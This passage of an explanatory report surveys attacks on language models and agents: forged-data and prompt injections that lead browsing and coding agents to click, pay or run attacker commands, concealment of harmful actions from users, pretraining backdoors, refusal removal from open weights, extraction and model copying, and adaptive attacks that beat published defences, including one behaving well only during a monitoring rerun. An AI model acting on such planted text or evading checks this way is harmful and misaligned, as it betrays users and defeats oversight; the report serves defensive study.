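The imitation doesn't have to be exact. Software normally marks punctuation inside a message as ordinary text, and a strict parser treats it as text. The six models that Choi and colleagues tested, released in 2025 by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, often treated the marked punctuation as real structure anyway, and using the wrong characters worked about as well. The models accepted the forged data in 31% to 43% of cases in a common data format, and in 33% to 100% with simplified web pages.

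The attacks also worked on finished products. In three agents that browse the web (Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source Nanobrowser), a planted product review could lead the agent to click a button the attacker had chosen, such as one that buys something. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, resisted this attack because it gives the items on a page random labels that an attacker cannot predict. In three coding agents (Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI), a comment with a forged author could pass for a fix from the project's maintainer, so the agent would run the attacker's command. A forged record of a code review could also lead these agents to accept malicious code they had never examined.

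Most of these products ask the user to approve risky steps, but this gave limited protection. Claude in Chrome asked for permission to click without specifying what it would click. The coding agents explained their requests, but the explanations were based on the forged facts and so looked reasonable.

Data injection does not fit the usual definition of prompt injection, since the model does not treat the attacker's text as an instruction to follow. Choi and colleagues still class it as indirect prompt injection because the attacker has the same access and aim. That seems right, provided the definition covers any case in which a model gives text more authority than its source has. This definition still excludes ordinary lies. If a screening model accepts a job applicant's invented work experience, it has relied too much on the claim but correctly attributed it to the applicant.

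Choi and colleagues also tested both attacks on an agent running GPT-5.2, where 0.2% of 935 ordinary injections succeeded, compared with 49.1% of 108 data injections. With various defences added, the success rate of ordinary injections ranged from 0.0% to 0.7%. Only one defence stopped every data injection, and with it the agent completed far fewer tasks. The gap between the two attacks probably exaggerates how well models resist planted instructions, because the ordinary injections came from AgentDojo, an existing public benchmark, while the data injections were new. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) showed that adaptive attacks can get past defences that do well against older attacks.

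Data injection works only if the attacker knows how the agent formats its data. Anyone can inspect software that runs on their own computer, but some formats exist only on the company's servers. Choi told The Hacker News that the team had recovered even those by jailbreaking the models, though some took more effort than others. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic confirmed that the attack was valid, but Choi had not heard of any fix. The Hacker News found no public report of anyone using the attack outside research.

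### Why agents raise the stakes

A chatbot that follows a planted instruction gives a misleading answer, but an agent may send a message, run a command or spend money. David C suggests judging the worst case by imagining the attacker has direct access to all the agent's tools. Research on these attacks already concentrates on agents. Of the 49 types of indirect injection that Iyer and colleagues classify, 45 are meant to hijack systems and tools and four to disrupt a service.

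The danger depends on what an agent can do in combination. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against giving one agent all three of the following: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. An attacker can plant an instruction in the content that makes such an agent look up the data and send it to the attacker. Removing any one of these blocks this route for stealing data, and some developers now limit the combinations they allow. Other harms don't require all three, and an agent can hide the email about the contract deadline, for instance, without an outside channel.

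An agent also takes many steps in a row, and each can build on the last. Ariel Fogel, an OWASP contributor, warned that one injection can now set off a chain of real actions (Infosecurity Magazine, *Infosecurity Europe*, 2026). He added that lists of pre-approved commands have sometimes made attacks easier because they already included the commands the attacker needed.

### How often attacks on agents succeed

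The broadest recent figures come from a competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, all operating as agents in simulated tasks. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and, in nearly every scenario, gave the user no sign of it in its final reply. Overall, 8,648 attempts (3.2%) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

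| Type of agent | Share of attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Agents using tools such as email or shopping services | 4.82% |
| Agents operating a computer through its screen | 3.13% |
| Coding agents | 2.51% |

The models look much weaker when measured by scenario instead of by attempt. Participants found at least one working attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios, and on Claude Opus 4.5 in 13. Thirteen is fewer than the success rate alone would suggest. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5, or about 324 per scenario. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, at least one would have worked in about 80% of the scenarios, or roughly 30. This estimate is rough because participants did not spread their attempts evenly, but the model probably resisted attacks much better in some scenarios than in others.

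The requirement to hide the action also lowers the success rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its final reply hid the action in about half of those. A user might notice the rest, though perhaps only after the money had been sent.

As with jailbreaks, general capability does not explain the differences well. Attacks succeeded slightly less often on models that scored higher on a test of scientific knowledge, but the correlation was weak and could easily have been chance (r = −0.31, p = 0.3). Models from several companies shared many of the weaknesses. One attack template, with small changes, worked on nine models and in 21 of the organisers' 41 scenarios. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, while attacks that had beaten the open-weight model Qwen3 VL never worked on Claude Opus 4.5.

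Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, since participants could see the conversation and knew which action to aim for. A real attacker usually has to guess both. But a real attacker may be able to send a second message after seeing how the agent responded, which the competition did not allow. Most of the models also ran with their reasoning switched off. In a separate replay, previously successful attacks worked against Kimi K2 30% of the time with reasoning and 35% without it.

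*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports an earlier competition, with 1.8 million attempts on 22 models. Indirect injections succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct attacks 5.7%, which suggests that models were less well defended against fetched content than against their users. The competition's published average was 12.7%, but its roughly 62,000 successes were 3.4% of all attempts, so the average must have been calculated differently. The later 3.2% should therefore not be read as a large improvement on the 27.1%.

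### Attacks outside the laboratory

These rates apply only when somebody attacks. The risk to an ordinary user also depends on how much of the material an agent reads is hostile, and there is little evidence on that. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) describes two searches of the public web, by Google and by the security company Forcepoint. Google found that malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but this does not show how common they are. Many of the planted instructions were pranks or attempts to influence summaries, and neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. Forcepoint did find the same templates on several sites, which suggests that people are sharing tools.

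Some of the instructions were plainly criminal in purpose. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* reports that Forcepoint found attempts to make agents delete files, reveal secret keys and send $5,000 through PayPal. These were real attempts, but finding the instructions on a website does not show that any agent obeyed them.

The best-documented case from 2026 comes closer to showing harm. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* reports on a criminal's website that the security company Zscaler investigated. The site offered a fake software library and hid instructions telling AI agents to pay a small licence fee in cryptocurrency. Zscaler tried the site on 26 models in a sealed test environment, and four paid: two of Meta's Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The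 attacker's wallet had received some payments from elsewhere, but none for the amount the site requested, and Zscaler found no one who had lost money to the site.

Researchers have also broken products in wide use. In June 2025, Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw that let a single email make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak internal files without the user clicking anything. The Hacker News notes that Microsoft fixed it and that no one reported any abuse. By August 2026, criminals had begun to develop tools for such attacks, according to Underhill's *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026).

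None of these reports identifies a confirmed victim of a criminal prompt injection. That is some evidence that losses have so far been small, but victims may be hard to find. Zscaler's research director suspects that the attackers kept their fees between $1 and $5 to avoid fraud alerts, and a user whose agent paid might see only a finished task and a small charge.

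## Attacks on training data, weights and confidential information

Jailbreaks and prompt injections attack a trained model through its context. Some attackers act earlier, by planting text in a model's training data. Others download an open-weight model and change its weights. Still others only want the private information a model holds.

### Data poisoning and backdoors

Data poisoning means planting material in training data to change how the trained model behaves. The change can be general, such as a preference for one car maker over another. A backdoor is narrower: a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Write f₀ for a model trained on clean data, f for the poisoned one, t for the trigger and b for the behaviour the attacker wants. For almost every ordinary input x, a good backdoor satisfies

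f(x) ≈ f₀(x) and f(x + t) ≈ b

so the model passes any test that leaves out the trigger. Guessing the trigger is hopeless without a clue, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵ different triggers of three tokens.

Attackers can tamper with training data because developers take much of the text for pretraining, the first stage of training, from the public web. Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, so an attacker can buy a lapsed address and put new material there. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an estimate that poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M, a collection of some 400 million images, in this way would cost about $60.

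In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how much poisoned data a backdoor needs. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents mixed in at random. Each poisoned document consisted of ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

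They measured success by perplexity, which is high when a model's output is made up of improbable tokens. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant visibly degraded text. The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. This was true even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

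Two further experiments suggest that the result is not limited to backdoors that produce gibberish. In one, Souly and colleagues resumed the training of a 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German at the trigger. The share of poisoned examples ranged from 0.1% to 5%, but success depended on the number the model had been trained on. In the other, they fine-tuned a chat model (trained it further on a smaller dataset) so that the trigger made it answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how many poisoned ones the attack needed. *SilentCall* (2026) reports the same dependence on the number of poisoned examples for backdoors that make an agent secretly call a tool. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, however, the agent also misbehaved without the trigger.

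### Why a fixed count matters

Earlier experiments assumed that the attacker controlled a percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them total 420,000 tokens. The table compares the percentage assumption with a fixed 250 documents. The last row is a hypothetical larger training run, and nobody has shown that 250 documents would be enough there.

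| Training tokens | Share made up by 250 documents | Documents needed to reach 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion (the 600-million-parameter model) | 0.0035% | About 7,100 |
| 260 billion (the 13-billion-parameter model) | 0.00016% | About 155,000 |
| 15 trillion (hypothetical) | 0.0000028% | About 8.9 million |

Because attackers need a fixed number of poisoned documents rather than a fixed percentage of the training data, larger datasets don't protect models by diluting the poison. If attackers needed a fixed percentage, an attack on the largest datasets would take millions of documents. Larger datasets are even a disadvantage, because a developer who collects more of the web also collects more pages where strangers can add text.

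A likely reason for the fixed count is that clean text barely affects what a model learns about the trigger. If the trigger appears only in poisoned documents, each of them strengthens its link to the bad behaviour, and very few clean documents weaken it. But when Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text alone, the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned documents.

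General damage to a model is a different matter, and there the share does count. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models with a share ε of corrupted text and measured Δ, the relative increase in perplexity on clean text. Their results fit

Δ ≈ C × εᵃ

where C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. They also proved that if the training objective varied smoothly with ε around a well-behaved optimum, a would generally be 2, because the slope at an optimum is zero and the first effect to appear is the squared one. Doubling the poison would then quadruple the damage. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, which they attribute to rare examples that carry much of what a model learns.

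### What remains unknown about poisoning

Souly and colleagues tested simple behaviours in models far smaller than today's largest, and they did not check whether backdoors from pretraining survive realistic safety training. Anthropic, which took part in the study, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, have since tested a much more dangerous behaviour. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then trained each model, on only clean data, to act as an agent that operates a computer by typed commands. The poisoning was meant to make the agent download and run a program of the attacker's choosing when it encountered the trigger.

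The backdoor survived. When the trigger was ordinary text that a user's own request might contain, the largest model produced the malicious command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 51.9% and 13.1% for the smaller models. With a rare string as the trigger, the largest model's figure was 10.5%. Allowing 32 tries makes the attack look more reliable than it is, since a success rate of only about 8% per try would produce the 92.7% figure if the tries were independent. Without the trigger, the models almost never produced the command, and they did as well as clean models on tests of ability, so those tests did not reveal the backdoor.

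At 0.1%, though, the poison amounts to roughly 500,000 documents. Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 documents with the rare trigger, ten times the number Souly and colleagues used. In a single training run, the largest model then produced the command on 1.4% of prompts. With 50,000 documents the rate was 0.8%, so chance clearly has a large effect at this level. The 250-document result therefore does not carry over to malicious actions by an agent, at least at these model sizes. Every model trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment cannot show whether the success of such attacks depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the training data.

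Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found the opposite effect of size in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters and planted a general preference between two companies instead of a backdoor. With 0.1% poison, the largest model favoured the attacker's choice 71.5% of the time after pretraining, against 52.5% for a clean model. Clean instruction training cut that 19-point gap to 2.6 points. After this training, the smallest model kept about 40% of its shift and the largest under 15%. The trigger may explain why Hu and colleagues found the reverse. Clean training includes plenty of ordinary questions and answers that could weaken a general preference, but it contains no examples of a trigger followed by good behaviour.

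Poison also has to get into the training set. Graf and colleagues estimated the chance that text posted as a public comment would do so, using a sample of web pages and the filters of one openly documented dataset. About 3.4% of pages carried comments, text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those got through the filters:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

At 0.13%, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents, and most of those pages would turn out to have no comments. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting. But the two figures in their calculation are poorly matched, because the 0.13% comes from short, natural questions and answers, while the 250 comes from long documents full of gibberish. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training. Graf and colleagues found that this removed gibberish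 poison, but about two thirds of planted claims survived. They simulated the comments rather than posting them on live sites.

Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker must commit first and the developer can then inspect both the data and the model. It adds that attackers' main constraint was already getting anything into the dataset, since someone with one guaranteed page could simply make it longer. This advantage is smaller when the defender does not know what to look for. Hu and colleagues' most effective documents were ordinary prose, which a filter for chat-like text would not catch. Inspecting the finished model can help a little. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that, on a model with a known backdoor, found phrases similar in meaning to the trigger. None of them activated the backdoor,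 so an investigator would have had a clue but could not have used the phrases to demonstrate that the backdoor existed.

### Removing refusal by further training

An attacker who has a model's weights can train it further on harmful requests paired with compliant answers, which makes such answers more probable. This takes little training because, as Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) point out in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, pretraining has already given the model much of the harmful knowledge, and the attacker often only needs to remove refusal. Because refusal is shallow, a handful of harmful examples can be enough to suppress it, and even training on harmless material sometimes weakens it by accident.

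Changing the weights is a stronger attack than any input. Let H(θ, x) measure the harm in the answer that a model with weights θ gives to input x. An ordinary user can search only over inputs, while someone with the weights can search over both:

maximise over x: H(θ, x)

maximise over θ′ and x: H(θ′, x)

The second maximum can never be smaller than the first, because the attacker can leave the weights unchanged (θ′ = θ) and use any jailbreak that works. In practice it is much larger, because a hosted model has classifiers, query limits and staff who can close an account, and an attacker running the model on their own computer faces none of these. Attackers can also teach the model something it never knew, or publish the altered copy so that other people need no skill.

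### Tamper resistance and removing knowledge

Some researchers try to train models so that later tampering fails. One method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), simulates attacks during training. In simplified form, it solves

minimise over θ: the average over simulated attacks A of [ L(A(θ)) ] + λ × R(θ)

where A(θ) stands for the weights after an attack, L is high when the attacked model prefers harmful answers to refusals, R measures damage to ordinary abilities and λ sets the balance. This resembles Mądry and colleagues' training against adversarial images, and it has a similar weakness, since it prepares the model only for attacks like the simulated ones. Another method, called SEAM, arranges the weights so that training on harmful answers also damages the model's general ability. An attacker would then end up with a compliant but useless model.

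Kuo and colleagues bypassed both SEAM and TAR without any further training. They erased a refusal direction from the weights of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, much as Arditi and colleagues had done, and tested it on a standard set of harmful requests. The share of requests that produced harmful answers rose from 13% to 85% with ordinary safety training, from 2% to 73% with SEAM and from 5% to 26% with TAR. These figures count a request as a success if any of 96 versions of the attack worked, but ten well-chosen versions achieved on average 85% of the full effect. A much simpler attack, which started the model's answer with one agreeable sentence, added only a few percentage points.

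TAR clearly did better on that set. On another set, Kuo and colleagues give TAR's failure rate as 33% in one place and 77% elsewhere, so the size of its advantage is uncertain. They also propose including the erasure attack in training, and report that this lowers attack success rates by 10% to 20%.

In *TamperBench*, the widest test so far, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, five of which had published defences. For each pairing of attack and model, they searched 40 versions of the attack and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than 10%. That limit matters because some tampered models agree to everything but have lost the ability to help. Tampering could push all 21 models above 0.74 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1.

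According to a review cited by Hossain and colleagues, papers by developers of defences commonly report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile training, but independent testers find that the best methods last several hundred. An independent tester can choose an attack that the defence's designers did not anticipate, as a real attacker would.

If refusal is so easy to remove, a developer might remove the dangerous knowledge instead. Unlearning attempts this after pretraining by training the model to do badly on a chosen subject. SEAM includes an unlearning step, but Kuo and colleagues' results suggest that much of the knowledge remained, since erasing a single direction does not add knowledge of chemistry. A developer cannot tell from ordinary questions whether a model that fails to answer has lost the knowledge or only stopped using it.

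*Deep Ignorance* (2025) argues for filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining data of open-weight models instead. This has a sounder basis than suppressing what a model has already learned, because an attacker has to teach the model the missing knowledge, which takes suitable text and more training. However, a filter will miss some dangerous documents and discard some useful science, and a developer who finds a gap afterwards may have to pretrain again. An attacker who has the removed documents can also put them in the model's context.

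### Extracting training text

Attackers may use extraction attacks to recover text from the training data, an application's hidden instructions, or the model itself, or to learn whether a particular text was in the training data.

Models sometimes memorise passages word for word. If an attacker supplies the opening of a 50-token passage, the chance that the model completes it exactly is the product of the chances of each correct token:

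P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

If a model has a 99% chance of producing each token correctly, it reproduces the whole passage 61% of the time. At 90% per token, it does so about once in 194 tries, and at 50% practically never. Long exact matches are therefore strong evidence of memorisation, unless the text is predictable, like a list of numbers. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that models memorise more when they are larger or see the same text repeatedly.

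*Extracting books from production language models* (2026) tested four commercial models on fourteen books. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 reproduced training text without a jailbreak. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced the most text, but fourteen books tested during a single period are too small a sample to rank the companies. Extraction also gives only a lower limit on what a model has memorised, because a failed attempt may just mean that the attacker used the wrong prompt.

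*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) later showed that fine-tuning could restore word-for-word recall of copyrighted books in models from three providers. Training a model on one author's work brought out passages by unrelated authors, in other languages as well. The fine-tuning cannot have taught the models those passages, so the models must have memorised them earlier. As with refusal, the developers had suppressed the behaviour without removing the underlying material.

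### Membership inference and hidden instructions

Membership inference means deciding whether a particular text was in the training data. It can do harm even if the attacker already has the text. If a model trained only on the records of a cancer clinic, showing that somebody's record was among them reveals the diagnosis. The simplest test uses the model's loss, which tends to be lower on text it has trained on, and declares a text x a member if

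L(θ, x) < τ

for some threshold τ. Common phrases have a low loss anyway, so better tests compare the result with what a model that had never seen the text would give.

Even a fairly good membership test can mislead when few of the candidate texts were in the training data. Suppose 100 of 10,000 candidates were, and the test detects half of them but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It then flags 50 members and 495 non-members, so a flagged text has only about a 9% chance of being a member. For language models, membership can also be ambiguous, because the training data may contain a near copy of a text or a long quotation from it, but not the text itself.

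Successful extraction is better evidence, though it works only for memorised text. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* compared the recovered passages with two web collections totalling more than 8 trillion tokens, and about 61% of the passages appeared in neither. Yet 80 of the 81 books tested were in Books3 or LibGen, two collections of complete books. This circumstantial evidence points to training on whole copies, but it does not identify which copy a company used.

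An attacker who wants an application's hidden instructions usually tries to make it reveal its system prompt, either with a jailbreak or just by asking. Checking the result can be harder than getting it, since a language model can invent a plausible system prompt. Text that appears with the same wording in several fresh conversations is more likely to be genuine. An output filter can block an exact copy of the instructions but may miss a translation or a close summary. The safest course for the company is to put nothing in the system prompt that would do damage if it became public, and to keep passwords and keys in ordinary software that the model cannot read.

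### Copying a model

An attacker can copy a model's parameters or only its behaviour. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) gives the clearest result on parameters, recovering one complete layer of each of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20 in queries.

The attack exploits a fact of linear algebra. At its last step, a model turns an internal list of d numbers, h, into one score for each token in its vocabulary by multiplying it by a matrix W:

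scores = W × h

A model's vocabulary may hold tens of thousands of tokens, while its hidden dimension d is perhaps 1,000 or 2,000. However many questions the attacker asks, the lists of token scores can vary in at most d independent directions, so the attacker can find d by counting those directions. The directions also determine the model's final matrix W, apart from changes of coordinates that leave every output the same. Carlini and colleagues found that d was 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage. They also found the exact value for GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that extracting its whole final matrix would cost under $2,000.

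This was the first attack to extract precise parameters from commercial language models, but it recovered only one layer, which cannot work as a chatbot by itself. The attack also depended on detailed information about token scores, and OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response. The method does not extend easily to deeper layers, where outputs are not related to inputs by a single matrix multiplication.

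An attacker can copy a model's behaviour by collecting its answers and training another model to imitate them. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) did this with embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for use in search. Using only the outputs of models sold by OpenAI and Cohere, it cheaply trained small open models to mimic them closely. The copy need not share any parameters with the original. Removing detailed scores from an interface does not stop such copying, because the attacker learns from the same outputs that paying customers receive.

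### Who can still defend

| Attack | How clearly success can be defined | Who can defend |
|---|---|---|
| Planting a backdoor | Clearly, once somebody knows the trigger and the behaviour; the defender usually knows neither | The data collector before training; the developer by testing the model and limiting what an agent may do |
| Planting a general opinion | Poorly, since the planted text may look just like a sincere one | Mainly the data collector, by checking where text comes from |
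| Removing refusal from open weights | Clearly for a given test, but with no agreed limit on the attacker's effort | The developer before release; nobody afterwards |
| Recovering training text | Clearly for exact copies, less so for paraphrase | The data collector, by leaving out private or repeated text; the developer, by filtering outputs |
| Membership inference | Clearly, except for near copies | The data collector and the developer, before and during training |
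| Recovering hidden instructions | Clearly, if there is an original to compare | The application's developer |
| Copying parameters | Very clearly, as a numerical error | The company that runs the model, by limiting what its interface returns |
| Copying behaviour | By degrees, depending on the task | The same company, but only in part |

An attack can be clearly defined and still be hard to defend against. Anyone can test whether a tampered model still refuses harmful requests, and the tests have mostly found that it does not. Parameter copying was about as well defined, but companies could respond to it by changing a few features of their interfaces. Much of the difference lies in who controls the model during the attack. The operator of a hosted model can withdraw it or add a filter as soon as a weakness is found. The publisher of an open-weight model can release a better version, but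 everyone who downloaded the old one still has it.

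## How attacks and defences are measured, and why published results mislead

Even when researchers agree on what counts as a successful attack, they can report very different success rates for the same model. The rate depends on which requests they choose, how many attempts they allow, how they judge the answers, what the attacker knows about the defence and how much the attacker can spend. A low rate reported without these details may mean only that the test was easy for the model to pass.

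### One model, several success rates

Suppose a tester picks ten forbidden requests and tries each one 100 times. Twenty of the 1,000 attempts succeed, spread over nine of the requests. The developer can truthfully report a 2% success rate by counting successful attempts, and a critic can truthfully report 90% by counting requests that succeeded at least once. If all twenty successes had been on one request, the first rate would still be 2%, but the second would be 10%.

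If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Coverage of a recent set of results shows how easily a report can omit k. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan (2026) launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public comparison of models on 17 benchmarks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that prompt injections compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, and Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives the same percentages without mentioning the 15 attacks. Under the formula, these percentages correspond to success rates of about 0.16% and 17% per attempt. A reader who took the published figures for single-attempt rates would overstate Gemini's rate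 about fifteenfold and Nemotron's about fivefold.

The formula also gives Gemini 4 Argon a rate of about 79% within 1,000 attempts. That is probably too high, since attempts are rarely independent and a task that resists fifteen attacks may resist a thousand. The actual rate cannot be calculated from the published 2.3%.

The choice of requests matters as much as the number of attempts, because models comply more often with mild requests than with requests about nerve agents. The benchmark consortium MLCommons partly corrects for this by measuring how far each model's safety score falls under attack, which it calls the "Resilience Gap". None of the 39 models it tested kept its ordinary score. But an unsafe model can also have a small gap, because if it already answers many harmful requests when asked plainly, its score has less room to fall.

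### Who judges the answers

Early studies of jailbreaks searched each answer for stock refusal phrases and counted the attack as successful if they found none. Most researchers now use a second language model as the judge. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that many of these judges still treat anything other than a refusal as a success, even if the answer is harmless. If 60 of 100 attempts avoid a refusal but only 15 produce usable help, the attack's success rate is 60% or 15%, depending on the judge.

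Judges can also err in the developer's favour. An attack that disguises the harm in a model's answer may also hide it from the judge, which then records the attack as a failure. The problem gets worse when the defence and the judge are similar. Suppose an attack draws harmful answers to 50 of 100 requests, and the judge detects 40 of those answers. The developer then adds an output filter built on the same model as the judge, and it blocks those 40. The measured success rate falls from 40% to zero, but ten harmful answers still reach the attacker. Rando and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which a defence runs the benchmark's own judge internally and so gets a perfect score by definition.

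Human judges help only if they know the subject, and most people cannot tell whether instructions for a bomb would work. Scale AI's *Fortress*, a benchmark of national-security risks, uses a separate marking scheme for each request and a panel of model judges. A panel corrects individual mistakes, but not those that all its members share. Fortress also pairs every adversarial request with a harmless one, because otherwise a model that refused everything would get the best score.

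### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

*The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper by Nasr, Carlini and twelve colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions, tests twelve published defences against attackers who adapt to them. Most of these defences were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. Developers usually test such defences on a fixed collection of old attacks, or run a general-purpose automated search with little compute and without adjusting it to the defence.

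The team used existing ideas for its attacks but put more effort into them. Each attack repeatedly proposed candidate texts, scored how well they worked against the defended system, and used the best to propose better ones. In one version, an attacking model had 32 sessions per target, with five rounds in each to improve a candidate, and the team retrained it on the results. In another, one language model rewrote promising candidates while a second criticised them. The team also tried a gradient-based search on one defence. It chose the method it expected to work best in each case, and checked by hand that the attacks had not merely fooled the scoring.

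| Defence | Approach | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off parts of the context with special delimiters | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt found by automated search | 96% and 98% with two methods |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
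| StruQ | Trains the model against prompt injections | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains an agent's model against prompt injections | 96% |
| Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Put a separate detector around the model | Above 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Puts a separate detector around the model | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Tests whether an input distracts a model from a secret task | Every case tested |
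| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

MetaSecAlign's developers had earlier reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo, the public benchmark of attacks on agents, and Data Sentinel's had reported that it detected almost every attack. When the team ran AgentDojo's standard attacks against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, it measured attack success rates as low as 1%. On the same benchmark, attacks that could adapt to these two defences succeeded more than 95% of the time.

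The MELON defence relies on the attacker not knowing about its second run, but an attack designed without knowledge of that run still succeeded 76% of the time. When the attacking model was given a full description of MELON, it soon found a way to behave well in the second run only, and the success rate rose to 95%. Secrecy therefore lowered the success rate by 19 percentage points, a benefit that would disappear once an attacker read the paper.

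The team also held a competition with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people attacked 40 combinations of defence, model and task in AgentDojo. Participants could see the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and learned immediately whether an attack had succeeded. Together they beat all 40 combinations. They produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching and 69 on MELON. On a subset of scenarios that the automated search also tried, the search succeeded in 69% and the participants in 100%.

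That last comparison somewhat favours the human attackers because it sets the combined efforts of a crowd against one algorithm, so a typical participant may not have beaten the search. Still, it shows that a defence can survive a good automated attack and then fall to somebody in a crowd, so passing the automated test is weak evidence of security.

The numbers in the table are also not estimates of real-world risk. *The Attacker Moves Second* tested whether each defence could be broken, not how many resources that would take. The team assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and gave the attacking software the detectors' confidence scores, which a commercial service could hide. The paper also warns against ranking the defences, because they faced different benchmarks. A company that wants to stop casual abuse might reasonably install a detector that a determined attacker can beat,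 and the paper accepts that detectors are useful for this. But the results do refute the original claim that almost no attacks succeed.

### The same mistake with images

Researchers who defended image classifiers had already made this mistake. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten published methods of detecting adversarial images. A year later, with Athalye, they showed in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that many defences had only made the gradient useless to standard attacks. The adversarial images still existed, and attackers could find them by approximating the gradient.

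*The Attacker Moves Second* argues that testing of language-model defences is now worse than testing of image defences was a decade earlier. One reason is that thorough tests of language-model defences are expensive. For images, simple algorithms that need little compute find attacks much better than people do, so a researcher can run a standard attack, adapt it to the defence in a few lines of code and learn a good deal from the result. No such algorithm exists for language models. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, the best-known automated search, needs about 256,000 queries to the target to produce one short suffix, and skilled people regularly do better by trial and error. A thorough test therefore needs skilled people, and few academic groups can pay for hundreds of them.

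Incentives make this worse, because the person who designs a defence usually also tests it, and finding a better attack makes the defence harder to publish. *The Attacker Moves Second* recommends that designers try to break their own defences by hand and release them in a form that others can easily attack. Neither step requires many resources, but both depend on the goodwill of the designers, who have the most to lose if an attack succeeds.

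### Harder to define, solve and evaluate

Rando and colleagues argued in February 2025 that careless testing is only part of the problem. In their view, adversarial problems involving language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the older ones involving images. They compare six research areas. Every difficulty they list applies to poisoning, but several do not apply to membership inference.

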